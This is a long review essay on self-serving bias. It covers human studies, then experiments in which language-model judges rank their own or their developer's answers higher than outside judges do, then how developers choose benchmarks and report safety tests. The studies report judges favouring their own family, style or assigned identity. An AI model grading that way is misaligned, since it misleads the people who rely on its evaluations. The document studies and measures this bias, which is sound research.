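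Suppose everyone scores about 90 out of 100 on an easy test. A student who knows only her own score might hedge by guessing that the others got 75, and conclude that she is above average. If everyone then scores 20 on a hard test, she might guess that the others got 35, and conclude that she is below average. Both guesses are reasonable given what she knows. As this account predicts, Moore and Small found that the error grew when people had accurate information about their own performance and shrank when they had accurate information about other people's.

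Knowing more about oneself is different from merely paying more attention to oneself. Windschitl (2008) notes that paying more attention to oneself has no obvious rational basis if information about other people would be just as useful. For example, it is fair for firm A to rely more on its own logs while it can't see firm B's, but not to ignore B's logs once B has published them.

The information account only partly explains the voting results. It makes sense for people to rely more on base rates when predicting strangers' behaviour, because a base rate is most useful to someone who knows nothing else. But people's extra knowledge about themselves should have made their predictions about themselves more accurate, and it didn't. People may ignore base rates whenever they have detailed knowledge, whether about themselves or someone else. When 92 students predicted their own and their roommates'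 behaviour over the academic year, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points for themselves and 11 for their roommates. They gave too little weight to base rates in both cases. An engineer who knew B's agent as well as A's might be too optimistic about both.

Other experiments do suggest that motive affects how people weigh evidence. In *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) ran three studies of people's theories about what makes someone successful. People tended to favour theories that flattered them when the experimenters put pressure on their self-esteem, but not otherwise. In an experiment by Ziva Kunda that Edwards and Smith describe, men and women read an argument that caffeine contributes to a disease that only women get. The women found it less convincing than the men did, although both presumably knew little about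 the topic.

Both accounts are probably partly right. The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. Better data should help if A misjudges B's agent because it knows too little about it, but if A's staff want B to fail, more data may just give them more to criticize.

### Seeing bias in other people

People often don't notice when they apply a double standard. Emily Pronin and colleagues use the term *bias blind spot* for the tendency to see biases readily in others but deny them in oneself. In one of their studies, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read about how a better-than-average bias could have affected them, and still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In another, people gave self-serving explanations of their test results. They called a peer's equally self-serving explanations biased but considered their own unbiased.

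Asking a developer's staff whether they have judged a competitor fairly is therefore of little use, even if they answer honestly. It is better to have them judge the evidence before they learn which company it is about.

### Treating anecdotes as evidence

The Bayesian defence, that surprising evidence deserves extra scrutiny, could explain many of these results, and recent experiments have tried to rule it out. Jettinghoff discusses one set by Celniker and Ditto (2024), in which participants rated the methods of the same politically contentious studies as more rigorous when they didn't know the results. This looks like bias, but Jettinghoff concedes that a surprising result might also make a reasonable person suspect an unreported mistake.

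Jettinghoff therefore tested whether people also treat weak evidence as stronger when it supports their views. He argues that even a strong prior belief doesn't justify counting one person's story as evidence about a national policy. In his first experiment, 445 Americans read either a doctor's account of witnessing a shooting or an economist's study of several hundred cities. What they read suggested that banning concealed handguns made communities either safer or less safe. Participants then said whether it counted as evidence that a logical truth seeker would consider. About 94% said yes when it supported their own attitude to guns, compared with 75% when it didn't.

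The doctor's story counted as evidence for 79% of the participants who read it, and the study for 88% of those who read that, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, 336 people each judged a study, an anecdote, an opinion poll and a pastor's opinion. Participants accepted the weak evidence much less often when they judged it alongside a study. About 12% accepted the anecdote if they saw the study first, compared with about 26% if they saw the weak evidence first. A company may get a similar benefit by opening its product launch with impressive demonstrations and showing the test results afterwards.

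Participants in the second experiment were again more likely to accept each of the four kinds of material as evidence when it suited them. People who counted an anecdote as evidence seem to have meant more than that it was technically a tiny amount of evidence, because across the last three experiments they rated its quality at about 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who didn't count it as evidence rated it 0.4, and people who counted the scientific study as evidence rated the study 2.4.

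Two preregistered experiments on taxing the wealthy, with 651 and 609 participants, gave broadly similar results. In the second, the advantages for welcome opinion polls and the pastor's welcome opinion were large enough to distinguish from chance, but the advantage for welcome anecdotes was not. In both experiments, people dismissed unwelcome studies more than they upgraded welcome weak evidence.

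Jettinghoff considers upgrading evidence much harder to defend as rational than dismissing it. That seems right, but his experiments don't fully separate what people want to be true from what they expect to be true. A person who already thinks gun bans fail may see a story about a failed ban as typical, and therefore more informative than a story about a success. To show that wishes alone are responsible, an experiment would need people whose hopes and expectations conflict, such as an engineer who wants her company's agent to win but expects it to lose.

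The last two experiments also tested a remedy. Before seeing any results, half the participants sorted general kinds of sources into evidence and non-evidence. For example, they decided whether one person's experience of looking for work after a tax rise could count as evidence about the economy, without knowing whether that person had found a job. Jettinghoff found no sign that these participants then treated weak evidence as stronger when it suited them. They still dismissed unwelcome studies, however, and the overall reduction in bias was clear in the first experiment but only marginal in the second. A buyer could do the same by deciding whether vendors' videos count as evidence before watching them. This would probably help the buyer avoid overrating A's three flawless bookings, but it would do less to stop a buyer who is determined to find fault with a careful study of B's agent.

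Other experiments in Jettinghoff's dissertation suggest that some people are right to say they are unbiased. He asked participants whether it is acceptable for goals other than accuracy to influence what someone believes. Those who disapproved of social and emotional goals having this influence showed no sign of a self-serving bias, while those who approved did. But even people who said they cared only about the evidence gave anecdotes more weight when they had a moral reason to want the conclusion. A developer who believes it would be dangerous for a less careful rival to win has such a reason.

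## Experiments with language models as judges of rival models

None of the experiments on people asked them to rate the same chatbot answer under two companies' names. This experiment is easy to run with language models, because a researcher can show the same model one answer thousands of times and change only one line of the instructions. The results matter because few laboratories can pay people to read thousands of long answers, so models now grade many of the tests that rank other models. Those rankings often include models from the judge's own family.

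A judge shows *self-preference* if it rates its own output, or things tied to its maker, higher than outside judges do. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarks. In the paper's own experiment, the two OpenAI judges showed the most self-preference.

### Telling self-preference from a better answer

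A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better. In Ansari and colleagues' test, the whole panel of judges put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first by a wide margin, so the fact that Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones does not by itself show bias. Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, had the weakest answers of the eight models. It ranked them above only 18.8% of competing answers, but that was still slightly higher than the other judges placed them.

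Ansari and colleagues get around this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Every judge ranks all the answers to a question, with 1 as the best rank. With J judges, the *Answer Rank Bias* for one answer is

D = (sum of the J − 1 outside judges' ranks) / (J − 1) − (the rank its own model gives it)

Suppose eight models answer a question, and the seven other than model A rank A's answer 3rd, 4th, 4th, 5th, 5th, 6th and 8th, an average of 5. If A ranks its own answer 2nd, its bias is 5 − 2 = +3. If the other models' average were also 2, the bias would be zero, even though A ranked itself above six of its seven rivals.

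The other solution is to check the judge against correct answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, call a judge's vote for its own answer legitimate when that answer was better and illegitimate when it was worse. For questions with no single right answer, they use other models' verdicts.

If a judge's answer is better than its rival's on 60% of questions, and the judge votes for itself on 90% of those and 40% of the rest, it votes for itself on 70% of all questions. The excess of 10 points is the difference between the 16% of questions where it wrongly votes for itself (40% of 40%) and the 6% where it wrongly votes for the rival (10% of 60%). A judge could therefore have an excess of zero and still vote for itself on many questions where the rival's answer is better.

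### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered all of them, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers were anonymous and in random order. The study covers 13,760 judgments, including those from a second test on simulated consultations and some smaller checks.

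On average, each judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight favoured themselves, though by very different amounts. The average ranks in the table follow from the win rates and biases that the researchers report.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
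| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

A benchmark graded only by Sol would rank Sol near the top, whereas the other judges ranked it slightly below the middle. Opus looks much less biased, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so its measured bias could hardly have exceeded 1. It was very close to that limit.

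The bias didn't depend much on the instructions. When the judges ranked answers on overall quality instead of the main test's five criteria, the average bias was 1.26, and it was positive in every medical specialty. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62, in the consultations, where each model played a doctor talking to a simulated patient. Conversation length made no clear difference there.

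Judges also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say this average can't establish whether a model also favours its sibling, because it includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. But siblings probably do favour each other, since including them should have cut the effect roughly in half if they had been neutral.

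Scores alone can hide a judge's preference for its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges gave them, but it ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. It was presumably strict in general, but slightly less so with its own answers.

The outside judges may be wrong. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers in the study by Ansari and colleagues, and Sol might recognize merits in its own work that the seven other models miss. But it is unlikely that all eight models are the best judges of themselves, and two judges that disagree about whose answer is better can't both be right.

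### When bad judging looks like self-preference

A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer simply because it still can't identify the right one. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, then having the judge compare it with the same opponent's answer. Only the extra support a judge gives its own inferior answer, relative to the replacement, counts as self-preference.

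On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1% support, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B's 30.6% support for its own wrong answers does not show self-preference, because it supported other models' wrong answers even more. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo also supported their own inferior news summaries about 20 points less than other models' inferior summaries.

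The researchers repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the self-preference they measured exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. They conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier work often attributed it to the wrong models. The control might remove too much if the replacement answer comes from a model that writes like the judge. A judge that prefers that style will then favor both answers, and the subtraction will hide the preference.

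The same objection applies to some of the medical results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give each an average rank of 4.5. If other judges ranked that judge's own answers 7th, random ranking alone would produce a bias of +2.5. Qwen 3.8 27B's bias of +0.32 could therefore come entirely from a small amount of random error. Random error can't explain the OpenAI results, because the other judges gave Sol's answers an average rank of 4.7, and random ranking would have moved them up by only 0.2 positions. It would have moved Opus's answers down.

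Some judges seem to be biased against themselves. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between paired answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as about equally good. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer regardless of the order in which the pair was presented, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a given answer when other models had written both. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had a difference close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose itself 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

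These results are evidence against the claim that all judges favour their own answers, but they don't quite show that Sonnet 4.5 underrates its own. Its answers may have been less appealing than their scores suggested, in which case other judges wouldn't have chosen them either. Yang and colleagues' baseline compares how the same judge treats different answers. Answer Rank Bias instead compares how several judges treat the same answer. Running both on the same models would help show which of the nine really underrate their own answers.

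### Giving the judge an answer key

Two recent benchmarks tested a model that was also serving as a judge, then tried other judges. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. Because GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models tested, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade every model's answers except its own. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts.

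GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 percentage points higher under its own grading than under Sonnet's. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS gained 0.20 points, while the other seven models gained less than 0.1 or lost a little. This pattern is consistent with a preference for OpenAI's models, but the differences are tiny. In the same audit, a badly chosen setting that cut off Qwen3.6's responses too early lowered its score on one benchmark by 85.9 points. Sonnet didn't regrade its own answers, so this check can't show whether GPT-5.4 marked Sonnet down.

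*RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models build web pages from example designs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded nine models and placed itself last. That doesn't rule out self-preference, since the Qwen judges also ranked themselves near the bottom, but still higher than other judges ranked them. A comparison between judges is more useful. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 graded the same pages for 32 of the 300 tasks, and all three judges produced similar patterns of scores. The paper reports no figure for self-preference, and 32 tasks might be too few to detect a small preference.

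A natural explanation is that self-preference shrinks when answers can be checked. GPT-5.4 saw the correct answer next to each response, and about 85% of its verdicts were on multiple-choice questions, so it mostly had to identify the model's answer and compare it with the key. Gemini judged web pages against lists of separate requirements, such as using the colours of a particular example. The medical judges had only broad criteria like accuracy and usefulness.

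Roytburg and colleagues' results partly support this. Their control removed about 99% of the apparent self-preference in maths, 83% in translation, 79% in following open-ended instructions and 68% in a test of truthfulness. But the results on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, don't support it. Its questions are multiple choice, yet seven of the eleven judges still gave their own wrong answers significantly more support than other models' wrong answers, by up to 23 points.

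The exception makes more sense given that the researchers had the answer key to MMLU and the judges didn't. By design, the judge had already got these questions wrong, and a judge that reasoned its way to option C once may well find the argument for it convincing again. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the judge may respond to a style of persuasion it picked up in training. On this view, the judge has to be given the correct answer, not just asked a question that has one.

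Breaking a judgment into objective-looking parts may not be enough to remove bias either. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Pombal and others in which self-preference persisted even when judges answered yes-or-no questions about fully objective criteria. Yang and colleagues had more success by having the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then going with the majority. This reduced the bias of the most biased judges by 31.5% on average.

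Part of the contrast also comes from how the studies score answers. A ranking makes a judge choose between nearly equal answers, so even a slight preference can move an answer several places. On a five-point scale, Opus gave its own medical answers only 0.02 points more than the other judges did, yet its bias in rank was nearly the largest possible. A judge that can only mark answers right or wrong has far fewer chances to express such a preference. The best test would give the same judges the same answers with and without an answer key, which neither audit did.

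### Telling a model who it is

The medical judges didn't know who had written the answers. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) instead tested models that had little to judge by except names. They ran 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025. In the basic task, a model saw two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of words like "love" and "hate", and had to write one of the names after each word.

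On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched good words with their own name and bad words with a rival's 87% to 98% of the time. When the researchers tested GPT-4o through its programming interface (API), the preference disappeared, with results of 51% and 53%. The website seems to start each conversation with a line identifying the model as ChatGPT, which the API doesn't include. Without that line, GPT-4o could even identify itself as Claude.

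The researchers then supplied their own line telling each model which one it was. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini 94% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, but only 0.2% of the time when told it was Gemini. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash usually switched sides too, although it was roughly neutral between the two names when told it was ChatGPT. The effect appeared even for Kingo, a model the researchers had made up, and for the fictitious company behind it.

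The preference extended to real companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time as ChatGPT and 10% of the time as Gemini. The preference was weaker for chief executives, whose reputations also seemed to matter. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman even as ChatGPT, but by much more as Gemini.

Matching words to names is a long way from grading a rival, so Lehr and colleagues also asked for advice on business decisions. One scenario described an applicant for a marketing job who praised one model and dismissed another. The others described security software and a medical chatbot built on one model or its competitor. These are GPT-4o's average ratings on a seven-point scale when the choice was between GPT and Gemini:

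| What GPT-4o rated | Told it was ChatGPT: GPT option | Told it was ChatGPT: Gemini option | Told it was Gemini: GPT option | Told it was Gemini: Gemini option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| Security software | 5.74 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Safety of a medical chatbot | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.12 |

The researchers extended the swap test by changing the name of the judge as well as the name on the product. Across GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the option tied to the assigned identity got significantly higher ratings in 20 of 24 tests. They estimate that responses favoured that option 65.6% of the time and the other 34.4%. Asking the models to be neutral and unbiased barely helped, as responses still favoured that option 64.9% of the time in the six variants where they tried it.

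The gaps are mostly less than a quarter of a point, so they would decide only close contests. The job scenario also has a more innocent explanation. If an executive asks ChatGPT for advice, the company probably uses ChatGPT, and an applicant who dislikes it might be a slightly worse fit. A similar explanation is harder to find for the medical chatbot, because renaming the model that assesses it doesn't change how safe it is.

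### Why hiding names is not enough

Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured their own answers even when names were hidden. When the researchers revealed who wrote each answer to 200 of their medical questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15.

Judge models could favour their own answers without recognising them. A model that tends to write long answers with many headings may also prefer such answers, and so rank its own higher. Preferences that all the judges share can't produce a positive Answer Rank Bias, because they cancel out when one judge's ranking is compared with the others'. In the medical test, answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher, but that alone gives no model a positive score, which requires a judge to favour something about its own answers more than the other judges do.

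Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found more direct evidence. They measured how much more often a judge chose its own answers than strong outside models chose those same answers. They then had a model that took no part in the judging rewrite both competitors' answers in the same lively style. The excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers report that the rewriting mostly preserved the content. Style therefore probably accounts for much of the excess, though rewriting may also have made the weaker answers look better than they were.

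A judge that favors answers with headings, and tends to use headings itself, passes the swap test because switching the models' names doesn't change its verdicts. It applies the same rule to every model, but that rule favors answers written like its own. Changing the judge exposes this bias, which is one argument for panels of judges from several model families.

The results on names and on style are compatible because the experiments gave the judge different information. In Lehr and colleagues' scenarios, the products differed in almost nothing but name, so the name had a large influence. The medical judges had full answers to read, and a name added little. Lehr and colleagues also used names to tell the judge which model it was, while Ansari and colleagues used them to tell it who had written each answer. A label saying "GPT-5.6 Sol" can hardly lead a model to favor its own answer if it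 can't identify itself as Sol, and Lehr and colleagues found that some models can't identify themselves unless told what they are.

Models can also agree less with a statement when told that they wrote it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics under ten different labels for the author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Three of the four agreed less with statements attributed to them than with unlabelled ones, while OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more. In one case, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 50% when the statement had no label and 0% when told that it had written the statement itself. It explained that the statement contradicted the One-China policy.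 It seems to have held itself to a stricter standard because it had a position to keep to, which is a reason for asymmetry unrelated to self-preference.

These ratings measured agreement rather than quality, so they don't directly contradict the medical results. An experiment could separate the explanations by showing judges the same answers while independently varying which model the judge is told it is, which model is labeled as the author, and whether the answer keeps its original style. A preference based on style should follow the writing whatever the labels say, while one based on identity should follow the label that matches the name the judge was given.

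## What developers' release reports compare and what they leave out

When developers release a model, they usually publish an announcement with a table of benchmark scores, and often a technical report or an account of safety tests. They choose which benchmarks and rivals to include, and whether to test the rivals themselves or copy scores from elsewhere. Several researchers have systematically reviewed these documents to see what developers choose.

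### Which tests developers pick

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, read the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded by hand every benchmark the announcements mentioned and found 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. Even the most popular benchmark, the maths competition AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements.

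The 63.2% is a share of benchmarks, not of mentions, so a test that appeared once counts as much as AIME 2025. A score picked at random from an announcement is therefore more likely to come from a widely used test than that figure suggests. Baack and colleagues also counted who mentioned each benchmark, not whose scores were reported on it, so a developer may have run its rivals on a test that nobody else uses. In that case, though, the rivals' only scores on that test might come from a competitor.

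Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, and more than half of these dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A developer's own benchmark can use the same questions for every model and pass the swap test, but the developer may have written them knowing what its model does well.

Developers also describe the same test differently. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Some developers listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Two companies could therefore both claim to lead in reasoning based on tests that have little in common.

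The study covers one year and leaves out model cards, the longer documents in which developers often report safety results. One author sorted the benchmarks into categories, although the others reviewed the sorting. The number of developers that used each benchmark doesn't depend on those categories.

### Where the rivals' scores come from

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He drew them at random from 64 eligible reports linked in the documentation of a popular software library. In eight of the 40, developers re-ran all the rival models under one setup, and in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation. Only the report on Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, included both a re-run of every rival and a third-party evaluation.

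The figure of eight is a strict count. Türkoğlu's report-by-report coding marks another 20 reports as mixed, presumably because their developers re-ran some rivals but not others. For two reports the developers re-ran none, and for ten they didn't say. Most of the reports therefore contain at least some scores that the developer measured for its rivals, but readers often have to work out which ones.

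Copying a rival's published score can be fair to the rival, because the score usually comes from the rival's own developer, which had a strong incentive to find good settings. A developer that re-runs the rival tests both models under the same conditions and can report what they were, but it may have spent months adapting those conditions to its own model.

Language models did the coding in this study. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read all 40 reports and supplied a quotation for every answer, a script checked that the quotations existed, and Grok 4.7 settled disagreements. Claude and GPT agreed on 85% of reports about re-running, 82% about copying and 93% about third-party evaluation. None of the 40 reports comes from the three companies that made these models, so self-preference is a minor concern. But no human has checked the results, and the script could not check whether a model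 had understood the passage it quoted. With only 40 reports, a few mistakes could noticeably change a count of eight.

The sample also leaves out closed models and 80 model designs for which the library links no paper. Türkoğlu calls those designs the least documented, so reporting on open models in general may be worse than he found.

### One release table, line by line

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, describes how Amazon built a model of the same name by further training GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its clearly labelled table compares ten open models of similar size on 20 benchmarks and includes no closed models such as Claude or GPT-6. Leaving those out is reasonable for readers choosing an open model of this size, but it means the table can't show how far Rufus-Air is from the best models available.

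Amazon ran four of the ten models itself with one harness. These were Rufus-Air, Z.ai's own finished version GLM-4.5-Air, INTELLECT-3 and Nemotron-3-Super. It took the scores of the other six from public sources. Half of the rows are condensed here:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rufus-Air | Best rival that Amazon ran | Best copied score | Copied models with a score (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
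| IFBench | Following exact instructions | 76.9 | 68.6 | 76.1 | 4 |
| AIME 25 | Competition maths | 88.3 | 89.1 | 92.5 | 6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 76.4 | 71.6 | 82.7 | 6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 75.6 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 6 |
| Tau2-Airline | Airline customer service | 84.0 | 86.0 | 66.0 | 3 |
| Tau2-Telecom | Telecoms customer service | 93.0 | 72.4 | 95.0 | 4 |
| MCP-Atlas | Using software tools | 45.3 | 40.4 | 34.4 | 1 |
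| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 37.1 | 35.2 | 63.8 | 3 |
| HLE-Verified Gold | Expert-level questions | 51.1 | 46.9 | none | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 65.6 | 59.2 | 72.0 | 4 |

Amazon bolds the best score in each row among the four models it ran. The rule is sound because it depends on how Amazon obtained a score, not on whose score it is. But it can make Rufus-Air look better than the full table shows if a reader skims the bold figures. Across all 20 rows, Rufus-Air beats the three re-run rivals on 12 and ties for first on one. When the copied scores are included, it leads on only six. Those six include MCP-Atlas, where the table has a copied score for only one model, and HLE-Verified Gold, where it has none.

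Among the rivals whose scores were copied, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is the strongest, beating Rufus-Air on eight of the 15 rows where it has a score. Some of these scores probably aren't comparable, however. On Tau2-Airline, the four models that Amazon ran scored between 76 and 86, while the three copied scores range from 52 to 66. INTELLECT-3 beats Qwen3.5 by 10 points on this test and by 13 on a similar one about retail, but loses to it on all 13 other rows they share. Different test conditions would explain this better than INTELLECT-3 being unusually good at customer service. For example, the benchmark uses a model to simulate the customer, and changing that model could change every score. Similarly, Qwen3.5's 27-point lead on BrowseComp might come partly from a better search tool.

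Of the 120 cells for models whose scores Amazon copied from other sources, 62 have no score. Ring-flash has scores on only three benchmarks. Amazon couldn't copy results that its sources hadn't reported, so gaps in one developer's report carry over into its competitors' tables.

Amazon trained Rufus-Air in stages, each meant to improve a particular skill, and most of the 20 benchmarks measure those skills. That choice of benchmarks makes sense in a report about a training method, but it probably helps Rufus-Air in a ranking. The table's best evidence is the comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, which started from the same base model and ran in the same harness. Rufus-Air scored higher on 19 of the 20, although by only 0.2 points on one.

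The leading companies' tables can be harder to interpret. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also had Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards and restricted access. According to the benchmark tracker LLM Stats, Anthropic's launch table gave Mythos 5's score on the kinds of test where safeguards lowered Fable 5's results. R&D World (2026) lists the two versions separately. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0, Fable 5 84.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 83.4. For a customer with access only to Fable 5, the lead over GPT-5.5 is therefore 0.9 points instead of 4.6. Even that lead is uncertain, because OpenAI reported the GPT-5.5 score in its launch materials and used its own coding tool for the test.

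OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". It reported that Astra solved 74.1% of the 113 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1. The AI software company Vellum points out that Meta had reported 75.4% for its Muse Spark 1.3 earlier the same week. The gap is about one and a half tasks. If the tasks are independent, chance alone gives each score a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so these figures don't support either company's claim to be ahead.

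The choice of benchmarks can reverse a ranking even when every score is accurate. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that Astra beat Fable 5.1 on nearly every row of OpenAI's table, but that Fable 5.1 scored 66 to Astra's 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of nine evaluations.

### How often anyone else reports a score

Readers would depend less on a developer's table if someone else had tested the same models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the collection, 98.2% had results from only one party.

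That party is often an outsider. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 95.5% of models had only third-party results and 1.5% had only the developer's. The developer was the only source more often for benchmarks of AI agents (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The collection draws heavily on public leaderboards and is incomplete, so it may be missing results that other organisations have published.

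The researchers checked whether organisations agreed by comparing 181 groups of scores, each containing several organisations' results for the same model, benchmark and metric. They flagged groups whose highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a test marked out of 100. They flagged 94 groups (51.9%).

The paper also gives a figure of 7.2%, but the denominator is different: the roughly 900 pairs of a model and a benchmark that had results from more than one party. About 65 of these pairs had a gap above the threshold on at least one metric. A pair can have several metrics, which would explain how 65 pairs contain 94 groups with large gaps. Many of the 900 pairs probably had no two scores on the same metric, so they lower the percentage even though they couldn't have shown a gap.

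The 51.9% has the opposite problem, because the 181 groups seem to be an unusual selection. On MMLU-Pro alone, 166 models had results from two or more organisations, and only six entries showed a gap above the threshold. The 181 groups can't include all 166 of these models, because the remaining 15 groups could not contain the other 88 gaps. We therefore can't conclude that half of all published scores would move by five points if someone else ran the test.

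The gaps also can't show whom a tester favoured. Each gap is the highest score minus the lowest, so it is the same whether the developer's score was the high one or the low one, and some gaps don't involve the developer at all. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different ones. Chance can also push a gap over the threshold, which is the same for every benchmark. On a test with 30 questions, two more correct answers are enough to exceed it. Showing favouritism would require re-tests to check whether developers' scores are consistently too high for their own models or too low for their rivals'.

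Reuel and colleagues also compared how well developers and third parties documented their tests. In 180 cases where both had reported the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length, and the third parties' entries contained only 16.6% of them. The difference may partly reflect how the researchers collected the data. Much of the data came from testing software that can record settings automatically, whereas a developer might mention them in a footnote that never reached the database.

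### Safety tests, where a low score is good news

Developers have the opposite incentive when they test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A high score may oblige them to add safeguards, so they may have less reason to look for the settings that bring out the model's best performance.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist they had all helped write for reporting chemical and biological safety tests. Two analysts usually scored each test separately before the group agreed on a result, though only one did the first assessment of the Gemini report. The group then sent its assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them.

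The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The companies also left out different information. On a test of virology skills that all three used in some form, Google gave the margin of error but no scores from human experts, while the other two did the reverse.

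These omissions can change how dangerous a model looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. On a harder version that the test's creators later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

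The three reports are now more than a year old and came from companies that were already relatively open. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But none of the three stated concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusions. An outside critic, Stein-Perlman (2025), made the same complaint in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. Stein-Perlman notes that o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biological tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was not over its high-risk threshold and didn't explain how the results supported this.

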